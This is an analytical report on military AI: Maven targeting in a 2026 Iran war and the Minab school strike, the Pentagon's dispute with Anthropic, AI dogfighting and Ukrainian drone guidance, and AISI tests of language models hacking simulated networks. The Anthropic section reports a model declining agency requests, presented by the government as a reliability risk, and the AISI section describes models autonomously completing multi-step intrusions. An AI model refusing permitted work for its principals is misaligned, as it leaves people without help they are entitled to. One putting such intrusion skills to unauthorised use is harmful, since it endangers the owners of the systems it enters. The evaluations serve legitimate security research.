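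A rival claim implies a much faster pace. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. At that rate, it would have processed 4,000 in the first four days, and the just over 2,000 it struck would be a small majority. Over 38 days it would have processed 38,000, and the 13,000 it struck would be only about a third. His statement therefore fits the opening of the war fairly well but not the rest of it. The figure of 1,000 a day is also an estimate, because the Pentagon has not published a count of targets considered and rejected.

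Lacey writes of more than 13,000 *strikes*, and others have repeated this, but Caine said *targets*. The two counts can differ widely, because an airfield may be one target and take thirty bombs. The 38 days also cover only the major combat. The Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May, as LaPorta (2026) reports in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*, but American forces have kept striking Iran under other names.

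Maven's share of all this is harder to establish. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, and cites a Reuters story. That story is dated 20 March, when the official count had just passed 7,800, so it can't be the source of the total. Officials have made the narrower claim that Maven was used to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. It is also unclear which language model was used. Stanley has credited Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, but CBS News reported in March that Claude was so far the only large model operating on the department's classified systems.

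None of these numbers shows how many targets the military would have hit without AI. Montgomery thinks the United States could have fought the war without it, though this would have been "less desirable", and points out that traditional contractors supplied about 98% of the weapons. The war had cost $33.4 billion by the end of June, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

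The number of targets was also a poor guide to the result. In April Caine announced that the military had achieved its objectives, destroying about 80% of Iran's air defences and sinking more than 90% of its regular fleet. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Yet O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory.

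Lacey cites Maven's speed as evidence when he predicts that AI will control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that keeps people involved in the decisions will lose. The war with Iran doesn't refute him, because he has in mind two sides with comparable AI and accepts that the loser of the opening battle may refuse to give up. But the war doesn't support him either, because the side with by far the faster targeting process ran short of targets before it had defeated its enemy.

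### Fourteen minutes for each target

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift on a day when 1,000 potential targets arrive. They have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total, or an average of 14.4 minutes per target, if they take no breaks and only one reviewer checks each target. If two reviewers must check each target independently, each has an average of 7.2 minutes to do so.

The time available per target is 60*NH*/*T* minutes, where *N* is the number of reviewers, *H* the hours each one works and *T* the number of targets. Better software mostly raises *T*. At 5,000 targets a day, the same 20 people have less than three minutes for each. The military would need 100 reviewers to get back to 14.4 minutes. At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets struck a day, the 20 reviewers would have had 42 minutes for each, but only if they spent no time on targets they rejected.

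Software can also help with the review. Suppose it identifies 900 routine cases that take five minutes each. These take 4,500 minutes in total, leaving 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100 cases. This is a large improvement and the best argument for using AI here, but it depends on the sorting. If a record is wrong but looks ordinary, the software classes the case as routine and it gets only five minutes. That is enough time to confirm that a photograph matches the file, but not to order a new photograph or ask another agency whether the file is still correct.

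The figure of 20 reviewers is invented to match the size of the cell in the Army's exercises. The military hasn't said how many people reviewed targets in Iran or how long they took. Feldstein calls the time available "exceedingly small" but gives no figure.

### The school in Minab and other errors

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The Intercept reported in *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

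The main error seems to have been in the data. Officers believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, according to sources quoted by Egypt Independent. Satellite images show new, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sources also told CNN that the Pentagon's own targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, and that people ignored these warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If so, the software flagged the problem and people failed to act on it.

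Nobody has established publicly whether AI contributed. The New York Times reported that investigators have examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. O'Connor mentions media reports of over-reliance on AI, while CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in the strike. A faster process could have made such a mistake more likely, because it leaves less time to act on a warning. Armed forces also made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

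At the scale of the Iran war, even a very low error rate does serious harm. If one target in a thousand were wrong, 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes. Nobody outside the military knows the true rate, and possibly nobody inside does either. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

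Maven is usually compared with Israel's systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other infrastructure as targets, and Lavender recommends people. According to Lacey, commanders early in the war reportedly had 20 seconds to decide on a target from Lavender. At that speed, the 20 reviewers in the example could approve 43,200 targets a day. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they knew Lavender was wrong about roughly one person in ten. The Israeli army disputes their account and describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The 20-second and 10% figures both come from anonymous testimony, and no outsider has audited them.

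Lavender's task is also harder to check than Maven's original one. An analyst can usually tell from a drone image whether something is a tank, but whether a man belongs to an armed group has to be inferred from his phone, contacts and movements, and may remain uncertain even after his death. Gospel's task is between the two in difficulty, because a building's use can change while it looks the same from above. The error at Minab was of this kind. As language models are used to bring more reports and records into targeting, Maven depends more on such inferences, and accuracy figures for recognising vehicles become less informative.

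Some officials hoped that better recognition would spare civilians. Shabibi analyzed Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it did, and found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived. The rise is weak evidence against the software because the military keeps secret which strikes used it, and the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed at the same time.

### The dispute with Anthropic

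In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. By then Anthropic's model Claude had been running on classified networks for about a year. The Pentagon and Anthropic then had a dispute over the conditions of use.

Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, Harris and Cho quote its reasons: today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. It feared that a model might refuse a request mid-operation and get people killed.

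That fear has some basis, since a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker may object to the mission. But Anthropic's point about reliability is also a claim about safety in combat, and the military would normally listen to an engineer who warned that a missile's guidance was unreliable. The two sides also disagree about what the terms were. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, says the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would go far beyond the two exceptions. Neither exception covered Maven's work in Iran, where people approved the targets, and the military kept using Claude there after the talks collapsed.

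On 27 February 2026, the day before the war, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

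The appeals judges cited two incidents from the government's evidence. Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The majority held that the law requires only a reasonable concern about risk, whatever the supplier's intentions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law requires malice. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was installed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

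Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI says it kept to three "red lines" in its own deal with the Pentagon, on autonomous lethal weapons, mass surveillance of Americans and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's exceptions, so the quarrel may have been as much about wording and trust as about principle.

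According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that the remaining classified work would do the same by October. He said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A month later, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely"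 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)), which leaves open whether it used Claude for anything else.

Contracts and politics determined which language model the military used, but Maven used one throughout. A 2025 forecast that Maven would depend on language models a year later would have been right unless it named Claude.

Everyday obstacles also limit what soldiers and officials get from a model. GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, now offers models from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's. But one official, giving a personal impression, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieves what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil doesn't let the official build agents or connect a model to an email inbox.

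### What a forecaster could have seen in 2017

A well-informed person in 2017 could have predicted much of this. Image recognition had been improving quickly for five years, so it was reasonable to expect software to find more kinds of objects in more kinds of images. Writers in the 1990s had already predicted that many sources would be combined into a single picture of the battlefield. Anyone who expected the software to produce more targets could also have predicted the review bottleneck, because each reviewer would have less time per target unless the military hired more reviewers.

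The language model would have been much harder to predict. In June 2017, less than two months after Work's memo, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. A careful reader might have guessed that software would one day help sort intelligence reports. But it would have taken extraordinary luck to guess that nine years later a model trained largely on ordinary text would help pick out points of interest in a war and also write computer programs.

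Forecasters could have foreseen this kind of dispute with a supplier, at least after Google withdrew in 2018, but not its details. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, and few people would have expected the government to use a label meant for foreign adversaries against an American company. Google's behavior would also have misled forecasters, because the company left Maven under pressure from its staff but agreed eight years later to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

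The most predictable problem was a shortage of targets worth bombing, which had little to do with AI. O'Connor notes that General Curtis LeMay in Korea and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan had run into much the same problem as Cooper, with aircraft still available but few such targets left. A planner in 2017 who knew that history had good reason to doubt that a faster supply of targets would win a war, however well the software worked.

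## Autonomous flight in fighter tests and over Ukraine

Maven helps people choose targets, but other military software flies aircraft. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced American fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, but the US Air Force didn't sign its first production contracts for uncrewed fighters until June 2026. Ukraine instead put much simpler software on small drones and sent them to the front. More than 70 kinds of AI system were already in use when it ran its first large trial of onboard guidance under common conditions.

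### Five wins out of five

DARPA wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams had less than a year to build such a program for a simulated F-16. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. The best opponent learned by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It fought its own earlier versions, and whenever it beat them often enough, a copy joined the pool it trained against.

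*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the trials simplified real combat. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of its nose, with no bullets simulated. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet.

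The simulator also gave each program the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health, without sensor error, and the program could move the controls 50 times a second. The human pilot's headset displayed much of the same information, but he had to read it while flying.

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the contest between programs, beating Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Its program then beat an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5 to 0, mostly with quick, very accurate head-on gun attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Banger flew with a joystick and never fired a shot. He lasted longer in the fifth round by dodging the first passes.

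Five rounds against one pilot is a small sample. If the rounds were independent, a program that beat Banger only 55% of the time would still win all five about once in 20 tries. But luck probably doesn't explain the result, because Lockheed's program, which Heron had beaten easily, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same instructor course.

The trials' artificial conditions matter more. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agency's programme manager said the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment". Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the programs had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet.

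### Six years from the simulator to a production contract

| Step | Date | Time since the simulated win |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats a pilot in simulation | 20 August 2020 | – |
| AI first flies the X-62A test aircraft | December 2022 | 2 years 3 months |
| The X-62A meets a crewed F-16 | September 2023 | 3 years 1 month |
| The first of the new uncrewed fighters flies | August 2025 | 5 years |
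| First production contracts | 17 June 2026 | 5 years 10 months |
| Choice of the main software supplier | planned by summer 2027 | about 7 years |
| At least 500 aircraft | planned by 2032 | about 12 years |

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. On its first AI flights, it fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the results differed somewhat from those in the simulator, which the programme's manager thought was to be expected. DARPA had planned to test the software on small drones first, but it skipped that stage, which shortened the gap by a year or more, to 27 months.

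In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers that distance in just over a second. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and never had to take over. Defense News reports that officials refused to say how often the X-62A won, so there is no flight result to compare with the 5–0 result. The officials said they wanted to show that they could test such software safely.

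Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, though some of the changes may have had little to do with the AI. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft's front seat (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). His flight is good evidence that the Air Force trusted the aircraft, but little evidence of how well it fights.

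A later test had the same problem. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its software had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres at more than 100 test points, after training on billions of simulated missions. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the skill transferred robustly from simulation to flight. The company did not say how many missiles the aircraft would have escaped. The X-62A is due to get a radar, which will let testers see whether the software can identify threats itself. The 2020 programs didn't have to, because the simulator supplied the enemy's position.

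The Air Force is buying something more modest than the 2020 dogfighter. Its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take on some of the risk. The Aviationist expects the first ones to take off, patrol along set waypoints and land by themselves, and to release weapons when a person assigns the task. It expects missile evasion to come with a later generation. A forecaster who predicted robot dogfighters by 2026 from the 5–0 result in 2020 would have been wrong about both the aircraft's role and the timing.

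Building the aircraft took less time than other parts of the program. General Atomics flew its FQ-42A about 15 months after receiving its development contract, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Much of the rest of the time went to safety tests, choosing suppliers and finding money. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget request was the first to ask Congress for money to buy these aircraft rather than only develop them.

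General Atomics and Anduril will build the first jets, and three companies are competing to supply the software that flies them. One is Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021. The Air Force owns the specifications for connecting software to aircraft, so it can replace a program or move it to another jet.

In June the Air Force Secretary said he was confident of buying more than 150 combat-ready aircraft by the end of the decade. By September the plan was for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). If the Air Force had 150 at the end of 2029, it would need nearly 120 more a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032. The long-term goal is about 1,000, partly because many cheap aircraft may be more useful than a few good ones. The 500 is best read as a statement of intent, because buyers tend to be optimistic about such schedules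 and the forecasters of the 1990s were less accurate about physical systems than about information technology.

### How jamming cuts the link, and what replaces it

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine sends live video by radio to a pilot wearing goggles, who radios steering commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone stops receiving the pilot's commands.

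In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 5 km from a truck carrying a jammer, and both transmit at the same power. When the drone is 100 metres from the truck, the jammer's signal at the drone is (5,000/100)² = 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the pilot, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches. A drone that dives behind trees may lose the signal even without a jammer. So the link tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs to steer the drone.

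Onboard guidance takes over for those seconds. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Without needing a radio, the software then finds the same shape in each new video frame, measures its distance from the centre, and steers to bring it back. If smoke briefly hides the target, a second program trained on pictures of vehicles may find it again. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes modern drone AI as a system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

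A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 250 metres in that time. The software therefore has to do more than fly the drone in a straight line, but the task is still much narrower than dogfighting because the truck usually can't turn around and attack.

Both armies also use an alternative to AI, flying drones that unreel a thin optical fibre to carry video and commands without radio. The pilot keeps full control and jamming has no effect, but the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag.

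### Hit rates and who measured them

In the best-known comparison, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. If the estimate is even roughly right, this simple software matters far more to the war than the 5–0 result in 2020. But the estimate doesn't come from a controlled test in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Crews may also save the guided drones for the targets that suit them.

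Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology organisation, held their own trial in September 2026. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed and were recommended for procurement.

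This is good evidence that onboard guidance works against a moving vehicle and that several companies can supply it, but it doesn't give a precise hit rate. If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For a hit rate of 60%, that is about 65%. If seven companies all had a 60% hit rate, six or more would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. The published scenario also doesn't mention jamming, smoke, decoys or a comparison with hand-flown drones.

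The ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets, and more than 200 companies making AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). The ministry also reports that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number, and the increase could come from ten times as many launches with no change in accuracy. The ministry and Brave1 also promote the technology, and nobody independent has checked their counts.

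Similar software now guides interceptor drones, which hunt other drones such as the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, once an operator locks on to a Shahed, the interceptor flies at it by itself, despite bad weather, jamming or small operator errors. Picking out a drone should in one respect be easier than finding a truck under trees, because there is little else in the sky to confuse with it.

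### Choosing targets without a pilot

The September trial involved locking on to a vehicle near a known place. Ukraine's Hornet drones reportedly do more. Analysts told the BBC that people launch these drones towards a general area and that the drones then identify and track targets on their own (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, said that Ukraine can send hundreds of them more than 100 miles. The software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

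If that description is right, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon when people use it this way. The ministry insists that a human makes the decision to use AI in a strike. Both statements can be true, because a person decides to launch the drone and chooses the area but doesn't choose the individual truck. That control does less to prevent unintended harm if other people also use the road. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error during a 200 km flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, and expects operators to remain necessary even in the medium term.

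In a drone *swarm*, the drones exchange information and divide up the work, so hundreds of drones in the air at once are not necessarily a swarm. Swarms have been used in combat, but in far smaller groups than the word suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with only three drones. People picked the target area, and the drones then coordinated among themselves when to strike.

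Drones in larger groups have to communicate with each other by radio. The number of possible links rises from three among three drones to 4,950 among 100. A swarm doesn't need all of these links, and a short link between drones is harder to jam than a long one to a pilot. But a swarm that depends on its radio links is still vulnerable to the jamming that onboard guidance was meant to defeat.

### Why skill in a simulator transfers imperfectly

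Engineers have modelled the F-16's flight for decades, and the simulator's flight model has a good reputation. The opponent is much harder to model, and the dogfight contest provides an example.

Before the final, Lockheed's engineers tested their program in 300 practice fights against three opponents, chosen because they resembled rivals' earlier programs. Pope and colleagues report that it won 191, lost 57 and drew the rest. It then lost 16 to 4 to Heron's latest program. The simulator and rules were the same, although the practice fights had a wider mix of starting positions. The main difference was that Lockheed had not trained against this opponent. If skill transfers this badly between opponents inside one simulator, a program's win rate against past enemies is weak evidence of how it would perform against future ones.

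A real aircraft also has to estimate its opponent's position from a radar or camera that is noisy and sometimes fails. Engineers can prepare a program for this by randomly varying the simulated sensors and physics during training, so that real conditions resemble one more variation. Pope and colleagues planned to try this and to give the program incomplete information. The method works for faults that engineers can imagine, such as a blurred image or a late signal, but they can't add a decoy that nobody has built yet.

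Ukraine's developers have an advantage because they train on real combat footage, but that footage goes out of date. In 2024 Russian crews began welding large metal sheds over their tanks, and Russian infantry later made many of their attacks on motorcycles. A program trained on footage from 2023 would have had few examples of either. Developers have to collect and label new footage, retrain the program and install it on the drones, and by then Russian forces may have changed their vehicles again.

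Each defence disrupts a different part of the drone's task. Camouflage and smoke hide the target from the camera. Decoys cause the software to misidentify what it finds. Nets over supply roads and cages on vehicles stop a drone even when it has correctly identified its target, so better recognition helps little against them unless it can pick out a gap.

Cheap decoys can undo much of the gain from guidance software. Suppose a drone hits 75% of the targets it attacks but can't tell a real vehicle from a good decoy. If the enemy puts out three decoys for every vehicle, only a quarter of the attacks go to real vehicles, and the useful hit rate falls to about 19%, roughly the rate Bondar gave for drones without the guidance. The software would still score 75% in a trial without decoys. Letting a pilot choose the target would help only if the pilot could spot the decoys.

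Ukraine's approach still has one big advantage over the American one, which is that the enemy tests every change. The X-62A team could alter software within hours, but its opponent was a friendly pilot following agreed safety rules. A drone maker in Ukraine may learn within days that a new net has made its product useless. The drawback is that crews use many systems before anyone has properly measured their performance.

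### What general AI would add

The drone software described here follows shapes and recognises vehicles. None of it is general AI, or even a general-purpose model. The usual objection to putting a much more capable system on a small drone, that the drone has too little computing power and energy, is only partly true of current hardware.

Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super is a small computer for robots that cost $249 as a kit when it went on sale in late 2024. It has 8 gigabytes of memory and uses up to 25 watts. A drone with ten-inch propellers and a 2 kg load needs very roughly a kilowatt to hover, so the computer would add only 2–3% to the drone's power use, and energy is not the main problem with carrying one.

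Memory and speed are tighter constraints. A small language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers set in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes when each parameter uses four bits, so it fits in memory. To produce each *token*, a word or part of a word, the computer has to read nearly all the parameters from memory. It can read about 102 gigabytes per second, which limits the model to about 25 tokens per second. Such a model could perhaps describe a scene or interpret an order, but it would be a poor way to steer, since the tracker may need to correct the course for every video frame, often 30 times a second.

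The strongest models are much too large. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes at the same four bits. Nvidia's far more powerful Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes, and its kit cost $3,499 in 2025, several times the price of many small attack drones. A very large model is therefore unlikely to run on a disposable drone soon. A small one could, and small models keep improving. These limits matter much less for the Air Force's jet fighters, which have much more room, electricity and funding.

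A large model can also help from the ground. It could write and check changes to flight software, like the many the X-62A needed. It could label new combat footage for engineers to use in training a small recognition program for the drone. It could also plan routes around known jammers or suggest cheaper designs. These tasks involve language, code and planning, where general-purpose models are already strong, and the drone would carry only the results.

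The rest of the process would limit the gain. Suppose a response to a new decoy takes 30 days: ten to collect footage, ten to write and train the software, and ten to test it and get it to the troops. An AI that wrote and trained the software ten times faster would cut the total to 21 days. That could be decisive if the enemy changes its decoys every 25 days, but nearly worthless if it changes them every week. General AI might shorten the other steps too, for example by designing better tests, but somebody would still have to fly the drones, and the enemy may have the same AI.

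### What follows from the trend and what depends on the enemy

Some next steps need no breakthrough. More Ukrainian drones will probably carry onboard guidance, since the chips are cheap, several companies can supply the software, and the ministry wants to spread it as widely as possible. Drones should also fly farther without their pilots, because better cameras and recognition programs let them lock on from farther away. In the United States, uncrewed jets will probably enter service in the next few years for a limited set of tasks, even if the Air Force misses its target of 500.

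Hit rates are harder to extrapolate. A tenfold rise in guided hits gives Russia a stronger reason to buy decoys, nets and interceptors, so the software's success makes past hit rates a worse guide to future ones. Drones that search for their own targets are especially vulnerable to decoys, because no pilot checks what they have found. The value of large swarms depends on how well the enemy can jam the links between drones and whether it can shoot them down for less than they cost.

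The ministry could narrow some of this uncertainty by repeating the September course with jammers, smoke and fresh decoys, having pilots fly half the attempts by hand, and publishing every miss. The results would show how well the software currently copes with defences.

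## Cyber operations by general-purpose models

Fighter software and drone guidance reached armed forces through trials, contracts and factories, but the large language models that companies sell for writing software and other tasks became good at breaking into computers without any defence ministry ordering a weapon. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, announced that two large language models had broken into a simulated company network the first time AISI used it. The network had taken five months to build and secure.

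### From fixing programs to breaking into them

In a cyber operation, people break into somebody else's computers to steal information, alter it, or stop a system from working. They need a way in, often a software flaw or a stolen password. The first computer they reach is rarely the one they want, so they have to work out how the network is arranged and gain enough control to move through it, preferably without anyone noticing. Once they reach the right computer, they still have to copy or alter the information or disable the system.

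Much of the work in cyber operations resembles ordinary programming. A security flaw is usually a mistake in a program or its settings, and someone who can find and fix such mistakes has many of the skills needed to exploit them. Both jobs involve making a guess about unfamiliar code, testing the guess, and trying again when it fails. A computer can also check many of the results, so developers can train models on security problems as intensively as on coding.

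AISI's estimates show the two skills improving at nearly the same pace. This is consistent with one carrying over to the other, but doesn't prove it. AI companies also have good reasons to train models on security directly, since their customers want to find and fix flaws, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each kind of training contributed. Either way, the result is a civilian product that an intelligence service could use.

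### The 32-step test

AISI's main test in early 2026 was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database, and the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

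AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced the first complete solution in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also produced one within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI initially counted two successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5. AISI later raised the count to three.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
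|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. Even if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same underlying success rate, chance alone could produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The change from no successes by any earlier model to several by two companies' models is much stronger evidence of real improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

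A long chain of steps can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, so the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*³². At 90% per step, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability per step can take a model from almost never completing the attack to usually completing it.

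### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also uses a larger set of short, separate security tasks to estimate a time horizon, as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 at an 80% success rate. The equivalent doubling time from METR's software results was 4.2 months.

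Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of eight, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 34. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have brought that to about 40 minutes by April 2026. The true trend line was higher, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model of its time, but Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

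AISI warns against treating this as a new, faster trend. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the set can't show where the best models start to fail. Experts have been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It calls its fitted curve neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI leaves out any single model, but that check came before the two models that didn't fit the estimate.

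### A network without a planted way in

The Last Ones had weak defences and a route that its designers had planted for models to find. For its next test, Zero Energy, AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps to build a network with much stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

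According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were given only the objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took five hours, the figure reported in many headlines.

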